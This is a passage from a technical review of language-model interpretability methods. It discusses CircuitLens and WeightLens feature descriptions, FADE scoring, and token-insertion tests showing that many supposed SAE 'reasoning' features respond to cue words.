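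*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) has the same difficulty with a related method that clusters a task's examples by attribution. It lists the number of clusters, the distance measure and the algorithm among the choices that affect its results. The method also assumes that attribution scores reflect how the model works.

### Two features whose patterns were hard to see

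Feature 619 in layer 12 (L12F619) activates on references to things already mentioned, in sentences on many subjects. Golimblevskaia and colleagues show three of its clusters. The sentences within each cluster have something in common, but the general pattern appears only after masking, which shows that the tokens contributing through attention are the earlier mention or words such as "the", "this", "that", "former" and "latter".

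This is hard to see in full text. From the invented sentence "The council closed the old bridge in May, but cyclists still use the bridge at night," a reader might guess that the feature is about transport or local government. Masking would reduce the sentence to something like "bridge […] the bridge", and might reduce another about two drugs to "drugs […] the latter". Clustering by topic would separate these two sentences, and an explainer model would probably describe their subjects.

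The pattern is still an interpretation of selected examples. An easy test would be to write pairs of sentences, one where a noun appears for the first time and one where the same noun appears for the second time, and compare the activations.

Feature 91 in layer 21 (L21F91) activates on "on" and on certain verbs, and the tokens before the activation aren't enough to explain it either. CircuitLens can also calculate how much a feature contributed to each token the model generates next, which shows what L21F91's activations have in common.

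| End of the input | What the model wrote next | Combined pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "shall be conducted on" | "the basis of the results" | work … conducted on the basis |
| "is proposed" | "The mechanism is based on" | mechanism … is proposed … based on |
| "were identified" | "The targets were selected from" | targets … were identified … from |

Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe the feature's main effect as producing phrases like "the basis of" and "based on". The last row contains neither phrase, so the feature may promote a broader range of ways to state a source or a reason. A top-examples list would show "on", "proposed" and "identified" as pivot tokens, which don't suggest that the feature promotes such phrases. Neuronpedia's lists of promoted output tokens might help, but they come from the feature's weights and can't show a phrase several tokens long.

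This output analysis takes a lot of compute because each generated token requires another forward and backward pass through the model. On an Nvidia A100 processor, analysing the inputs of 1,000 features took about eight hours, and extending the analysis to 15 generated tokens would add about 12 hours. Features in early layers rarely affected the output directly. Features in later layers mostly affected the first generated token, though some influenced longer phrases.

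### Testing the descriptions with FADE

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored their descriptions with four measures from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. All four run from 0 to 1.

- Clarity tests whether a language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature. It compares the activations on those texts with activations on random natural texts.
- Responsiveness tests whether natural texts that contain the described concept activate the feature more than texts that don't. A judge model rates texts from different activation levels, and the score leaves out those that express the concept only partly.
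- Purity uses the same rated texts to test whether strong activations occur only on the described concept. A low score can mean that the feature also responds to something else.
- Faithfulness tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness are each calculated as |2 × AUC − 1|, where AUC is the same measure as in PRISM's tests. An AUC of 0.5 (chance level) gives a score of 0, and an AUC of 0.83 gives 0.66. Purity is the average precision over all possible activation thresholds.

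The formula printed by Puri and colleagues counts a tie as a loss, as PRISM's does. If a bad description left the feature at zero on every text, AUC would be 0 and clarity would be a perfect 1. Average clarity was as low as 0.14 on some layers, so the software presumably counts a tie as half a win, which would give such a description a clarity of 0.

Faithfulness compares the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is switched off, *R*₀, with the highest share at any other setting, *R*max:

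(*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀)

If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and 28% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. The score is 0 if no setting increases the share.

A single score isn't enough to evaluate a description. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". This description scores high on responsiveness and purity because it is close to the real pattern. But it scores low on clarity, because a language model asked for texts about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

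The comparison included two sets of descriptions based on activations alone, one from Neuronpedia and one from MaxAct*, a method that Puri and colleagues developed alongside the measures. MaxAct* randomly samples 15 examples from a feature's 1,000 highest activations and marks the activating tokens without removing any others. It searched 2.3 billion tokens of the Pile, while the standard version of CircuitLens used 24 million, about 1% as many. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also ran CircuitLens on top examples from the larger corpus.

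| Descriptions | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.64 / 0.47 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.43 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.52 / 0.64 / 0.54 |
| The same, plus WeightLens | 0.68 / 0.55 / 0.38 | 0.49 / 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.25 / 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.56 |
| CircuitLens, top examples from 2.3 billion | 0.82 / 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.73 / 0.62 |
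| Neuronpedia | 0.57 / 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 0.71 / 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | 0.49 / 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.17 / 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.71 / 0.64 |

*Clarity / responsiveness / purity. The CircuitLens rows include the output analysis.*

These figures are from the paper's appendix. Responsiveness and purity for layers 0, 7 and 12 are much lower in the main text, with no explanation. For example, the responsiveness of MaxAct* in layer 12 is 0.10 in the main text and 0.57 in the appendix. CircuitLens with the larger corpus has the highest clarity in all four layers in both versions. Its purity in layer 0 is the best in the appendix but among the worst in the main text, so the purity scores are hard to use.

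The fairest comparison is between the last row and CircuitLens on the larger corpus, since both draw on top examples from the same data. CircuitLens has higher clarity in every layer, by 0.10 to 0.33. This is good evidence that the pipeline as a whole makes descriptions more specific, but it doesn't show which part is responsible, because the masking, clustering, output analysis and prompt all differ from MaxAct*. The prompt alone might matter a lot, because a description that names particular words is easy to turn into texts that contain them. Using the same prompt with masked but unclustered examples, and again with unmasked ones, would separate these effects.

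With 24 million tokens, CircuitLens scores higher than MaxAct* on clarity in three of the four layers but lower on responsiveness and purity in all four. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that the results still depend on the dataset. They also conclude that sampling from the whole activation range represents a feature more faithfully, although it takes more memory. The scores don't support this conclusion, since top examples from the larger corpus did better on all three measures, but they can't refute it because corpus size changed along with the sampling rule.

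Faithfulness was close to zero for every method, at 0.02 or 0.03 in these four layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that similar concepts are spread over several transcoder features and layers, so changing one feature has little effect. They propose changing whole circuits (groups of connected features) instead. The low scores don't show that increasing a feature makes the model produce what its description predicts, so the L21F91 reading has no direct support from an intervention.

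### WeightLens: features that need only one token

For some features, the minimal example is a single token. WeightLens tries to find these tokens from the weights, without searching a corpus.

It starts by multiplying the feature's encoder by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and keeps tokens with unusually high results. It then looks for earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens already found for them, so it has to work through the model from layer 0 upwards. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model alone and keeps those that activate the feature. It merges different forms of a word, such as "prepare" and "preparing", into one entry and uses the resulting list as the description. No explainer model is necessary, and adding one to tidy up the list made little difference to the scores.

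Inheriting tokens from earlier features matters because the embeddings alone can be misleading. Feature 8684 in layer 20 activates on forms of "all", but the tokens that score highest under its weights are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its strongest useful connection is to a layer 18 feature whose weights give high scores to "all", "All" and "ALL".

Neuron to Graph's pruning also begins by running candidate tokens alone, but it tests only pivots from its top examples, whereas WeightLens can find a token that never occurred in a corpus. The test shows that a token can activate the feature by itself. It does not show that the token will do so in every context, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues assume. An earlier token could still suppress the activation, as Friedman and colleagues found for attention features.

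| Model | Features with a validated token description |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% |

In Gemma and Llama, the share falls sharply in the middle layers and partly recovers in later layers. For most features in these two models, WeightLens therefore found no token that it could validate. Many of these features probably depend on context, but some may respond to single tokens that the search missed.

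On features with validated descriptions, the lists compare well with longer descriptions. In layer 21 of Gemma, WeightLens scored 0.71 on clarity and 0.86 on responsiveness, while MaxAct* scored 0.53 and about 0.80. WeightLens scored lower on purity, at 0.65 against 0.74, probably because many of these features also respond to patterns that depend on context. Neuronpedia's descriptions also tended to score worse on features without a validated token, so those features are harder for both approaches.

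A validated list can miss the main pattern. Feature 9607 in layer 3 activates on "receptor" alone, and "receptor" is also common in its top texts. Neuronpedia labels the feature as Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. WeightLens found a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates feature 9607 by itself, so the test removed them. The final description mentions only "receptor", which is correct but leaves out the plotting code.

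### Attribution compared with corruption

Neuron to Graph replaces a token with padding and measures the activation again, which takes a separate run for each token. CircuitLens instead estimates every token's contribution from a forward and a backward pass over the original sentence. Because the model processes only ordinary text, a low score can't be caused by strange input.

Attribution can also credit tokens that substitute for each other. Recall the neuron that needs "E" and at least one of "iff" and "el" before "Tower". Suppose a transcoder feature behaves the same way because a head divides its attention between "iff" and "el", and each contributes 3. If an experimenter corrupts "iff", the head may give more attention to "el", so the activation hardly changes and "iff" seems unimportant. Attribution credits both tokens with their contributions, so the masked text would keep both, but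 a reader couldn't tell from it that either one would be enough.

Attribution holds the attention shares fixed, so it can't show what made a head attend to a token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". A head attends to "Sally" because the word before "Sally" matches the current word, "Aunt". Attribution shows that "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not that the first "Aunt" led the head to attend to it.

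Suppose the head gives "Sally" a share of 0.8 and the second factor is 10, so a feature that promotes "Sally" activates at 8. Replacing the first "Aunt" with padding might reduce the share to 0.1 and the activation to 1. Corruption would then give the first "Aunt" an importance of 1 − 1/8 ≈ 0.88. Attribution would give it almost none, so CircuitLens would mask it. L12F619 may well depend on a similar search for an earlier mention. Masking shows which mention the head found, but not how the head recognised it.

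Each contribution is also assigned to a position in the text, and by the middle layers *r*(*s*) already contains information that attention has brought in from tokens before *s*. For example, a later head can read information about a clause from the comma that follows it. CircuitLens would then keep the comma and mask the clause.

Ameisen and colleagues treat attributions as hypotheses to test by intervening on the model. In their graphs, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. This fairly strong correlation comes from a different type of transcoder and includes indirect paths, so it doesn't directly measure the accuracy of CircuitLens. Transcoders also reproduce the feed-forward layers imperfectly, so they can miss a contribution.

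A masked sentence from CircuitLens may not be a minimal example. The tokens it keeps had large estimated contributions, but CircuitLens doesn't check whether they are enough to activate the feature, or whether fewer would be. Replacing the masked tokens with padding and measuring the activation again would test whether the kept tokens are enough. This takes one extra run per sentence, or 100 per feature. Corrupting the few remaining tokens one at a time would then show which ones the activation depends on.

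## Inserting the key tokens into unrelated text

A masked sentence from CircuitLens shows which tokens probably activated a feature in that sentence, but not whether the same tokens would activate it in unrelated text. A label like "responds to backtracking" is wrong if the word "wait" activates the feature regardless of context. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took the tokens that most strongly activated supposed reasoning features, inserted them into text without reasoning, and measured the activation again.

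Reasoning text, the steps that a language model writes out before its answer, is full of words like "so", "first" and "wait". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that are active on these words, hypothesizing that the words mark moments of reasoning inside the model. Other researchers look for features that are more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. Both approaches could pick out a feature that only detects the words.

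### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 texts from the Pile, all cut to at most 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every text and ranked the features by Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean on reasoning text − mean on Pile text) / pooled standard deviation

Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features as candidates. They repeated this selection for several models and layers, and for two reasoning datasets. The datasets were s1K, which contains solutions to hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which covers science, logic puzzles and everyday decisions.

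The average *d* of the candidates was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the configuration (the combination of model, layer and dataset). The average difference is clear, but the activations on reasoning and Pile texts overlap a lot. For one set of candidates with an average *d* of 0.83, a random reasoning text activated the feature more than a random Pile text only 67% of the time. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates from one dataset were also candidates from the other, so most of them weren't general reasoning features even by this first test.

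### Finding and inserting the tokens

To find a feature's key tokens, Ma and colleagues averaged its activation over all occurrences of each token, and of each pair and triple of neighbouring tokens, in the reasoning texts. They then used eight strategies to insert some of the highest-ranked tokens into Pile texts, and compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 unchanged ones.

| Strategy | Change to the Pile text |
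|---|---|
| Prepend | three of the top ten tokens go at the beginning |
| Intersperse | three of the top ten are spread evenly through the text |
| Replace | three of the top ten replace random words |
| Comma list | three of the top ten go in as a list |
| Bigrams | two of the top 20 pairs go in at random positions |
| Trigram | one of the top ten triples goes in at a random position |
| In context (two versions) | top tokens go in together with tokens that often precede them |

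For example, prepending "wait", "so" and "let" to the invented sentence "The museum opens at ten" gives "wait so let The museum opens at ten".

Ma and colleagues calculated *d* again, this time between the texts with and without the inserted tokens. The strategy with the largest effect determined the feature's class:

- **Token-driven:** *d* is at least 0.8.
- **Partly token-driven:** *d* is at least 0.5 but below 0.8.
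- **Weakly token-driven:** *d* is at least 0.2 but below 0.5.
- **Context-dependent:** *d* is below 0.2, or the difference is not statistically significant.

The first three classes also require significance, but with 500 texts in each group, any *d* of 0.2 or more is significant. Taking the best of eight strategies doesn't distort the classes much, since chance typically changes *d* by only about 0.06.

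### How many features responded

| Model and layer | Token-driven | Partly | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 17 | 54 / 47 | 10 / 11 | 15 / 25 | 21 / 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 22 | 23 / 33 | 6 / 8 | 16 / 15 | 55 / 44 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 27 | 38 / 29 | 16 / 16 | 21 / 19 | 25 / 36 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, 17 | 58 / 46 | 13 / 15 | 19 / 18 | 10 / 21 |
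| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, 22 | 63 / 47 | 9 / 13 | 18 / 18 | 10 / 22 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, 27 | 66 / 39 | 9 / 15 | 14 / 18 | 11 / 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 46 / 25 | 12 / 14 | 19 / 20 | 23 / 41 |

*Features in each class, out of 100, on s1K / General Inquiry.*

The share of features that were token-driven to some degree ranged from 45% to 90% across configurations. Both extremes were on s1K, with the lowest share in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and the highest in layers 17 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported a range of 59% to 94% for a different set of 20 configurations.

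The share in the strongest class was much lower, from 23% to 66%, and exceeded half in only four of the 14 configurations. The difference was even clearer in two older Gemma 2 models, where between 43% and 56% of candidates were token-driven to some degree but at most 8% were in the strongest class. The claim that most reasoning features are driven by tokens therefore relies partly on counting small effects.

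The classification is reproducible. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) reran the whole procedure on the DeepSeek model with s1K and got 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, almost the same as the original result.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

A context-dependent feature might respond to reasoning, or to a phrase or style that the inserted tokens didn't reproduce. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these features per configuration using Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini read a feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts, then proposed an explanation of what the feature detects. In each round, it wrote two types of counterexamples, five of each.

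- A **false positive** fits the explanation but contains no reasoning. It counts if the activation is more than half the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts.
- A **false negative** is a paraphrase of a strongly activating reasoning text, with the same content in different words. It counts if the activation is below 5% of that maximum.

The search stopped once it had three valid counterexamples of each type, or after ten rounds. In the January version, Gemini wrote new reasoning texts for the false negatives instead of paraphrases. Paraphrases are a fairer test because a feature for reasoning about division could rightly stay inactive on reasoning about chess.

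None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. The 117 additional features from Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models did not qualify either.

This is a demanding test, because a few counterexamples are enough to reject a feature that is right most of the time. Even if only one in ten attempts at a false positive succeeded, 50 attempts would produce at least three false positives about 89% of the time. But Gemini rarely needed all 50. In figures covering 153 of the features, 75% of searches finished within two rounds, which means Gemini succeeded at least three times in ten or fewer attempts of each type.

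Some of the false positives are debatable. One begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" and then plans how to check them. The January version of the paper counts deliberate planning as reasoning, so a reasoning feature arguably should activate on this text. The false negatives avoid this problem because they keep the reasoning and still lose the activation. The paper doesn't report running the test on a feature whose meaning nobody disputes, such as one for French text, which would help show how often the test rejects a good feature.

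### Deletion and insertion on the same feature

Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct shows why an experimenter needs both deletion and insertion. The texts that activate it most are plans for solving simple sums, such as how many marbles Olivia has. Gemini's explanation was that the feature activates on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Since "need to" comes after "I", it can't affect that activation.

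Ma and colleagues didn't delete words from these texts, so the second result below is hypothetical.

| Text | Strong activation? |
|---|---|
| A plan for the marble sum, containing "First, I need to" | yes |
| "First, I" alone | suppose yes |
| "First, I need to wipe the table", followed by remarks about a messy kitchen | yes |
| The marble sum, reworded to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles" | no |

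Deletion would show that the feature doesn't need the marbles or the arithmetic, but not whether "First, I" also activates it in text that isn't reasoning. Inserting the phrase into a text about chores shows that it does, since the activation was about 677 on both kinds of text. Insertion alone wouldn't show which words of the phrase matter. A phrase that activates the feature on its own can also fail to do so in another text, for example after a token that suppresses the feature.

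Ma and colleagues classed feature 4010 as context-dependent, even though a fixed phrase seems to activate it on its own. Perhaps the right triple of tokens wasn't among the top ten, or the phrase has to come at the beginning of a text, as it does in the published false positives. "Context-dependent" therefore means only that the eight kinds of insertion they tested had little effect.

### What a rise in activation leaves open

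The label "token-driven" can also be misleading, because activation may rise a lot without reaching its full level. Ma and colleagues report the activations for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on s1K.

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Pile with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

They conclude from the means that inserted tokens have about the same effect as real reasoning text. Insertion closes 94% of the gap between the means, but only 36% of the gap between the medians. A few features with very high activations dominate the means, so much of the difference probably remains for a typical feature. This configuration also had the fewest token-driven features, and the gap may be smaller in others.

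A feature can also respond to a word and still carry information about its context. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on ordinary text, 6 when "wait" is inserted into that text, and 10 when "wait" marks a real change of plan. The insertion test could easily classify this feature as token-driven, although the context accounts for 4 of the 10. The test compares text with and without the word, but detecting the effect of context requires comparing the same word in both contexts.

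In the same configuration, prepending the tokens had the largest effect for 69.7% of the features, but it barely tests the new context. The activation on a prepended token can't depend on the text after it, so the test resembles WeightLens's check of tokens alone. The unrelated text matters only if the prepended tokens raise the activation on later tokens. Inserting tokens in the middle better tests whether a pattern works in other contexts, though it can make the text as unnatural as deletion does.

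Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and that information about reasoning might be spread across many features. They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations and recommend treating such features as hypotheses to test.

They also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cues. In their simplified model, the activation vector for a reasoning text is

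*h* = *a* · *v* + *b* · *g*

where *v* is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and *g* is the varied content of the reasoning, spread randomly over *m* other directions. A TopK SAE with *K* active features can represent the cue with one of them. On average, the share of the varied content that it keeps is at most

*K* · (2 ln(2*m*) + 2) / *m*

With *K* = 50 and *m* = 10,000, that is about 11%. The result depends on the assumption that no direction in *g* stands out. If backtracking had a strong direction of its own, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps the cue.

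### Later evidence about context

Lin and colleagues measured how much of the preceding text influences a feature. They calculated how sensitive its activation is to each token's embedding and turned the results into shares *pₜ* that add up to 1. Their measure, feature nonlocality, is the entropy of these shares:

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log₂ *pₜ*

If one token has all the influence, *H* is 0 bits. If eight tokens share it equally, *H* is 3 bits.

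Context-dependent features from the DeepSeek model had higher nonlocality than token-driven ones in 73% to 84% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the layer. The classes therefore reflect a real difference, but it is small. In layer 19, token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits and context-dependent ones 4.68, equivalent to an even spread over about 21 and 26 tokens. A feature for the name "Robert" in Gemma-2-2B had only 0.98 bits, so even the token-driven features seem sensitive to a fair amount of context in natural text. However, nonlocality measures how widely the influence is spread, not how much the context changes the activation.

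Lin and colleagues also compared paraphrases with texts whose tokens had been shuffled. Features with higher nonlocality tended to keep more of their activation on paraphrases relative to shuffled texts, but the correlation was only 0.27.

Other work suggests that models do represent reasoning in ways that wording doesn't fully explain. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compared passages with similar vocabulary but different reasoning operations. For all eight operations, the model's internal vectors tended to reflect the operation more than the vocabulary, though the effect was statistically clear for only five. This fits Ma and colleagues' suggestion that information about reasoning may be spread over many features.

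The way an SAE is trained may also matter. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, instead of on single-token activations. They then searched for features that detect particular kinds of reasoning and tested them on text rewritten to keep the reasoning without the usual cue words ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another") or the cue words without the reasoning ("Please wait by the entrance").

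With the cues removed, the backtracking feature from one passage-level SAE still detected 66% of the passages, while the backtracking features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The passage-level feature also mostly stayed inactive on texts that contained only the cues. Wang and colleagues didn't run a counterexample search like Gemini's, and the passage-level feature could still fail such a search, since it missed a third of the reworded passages.
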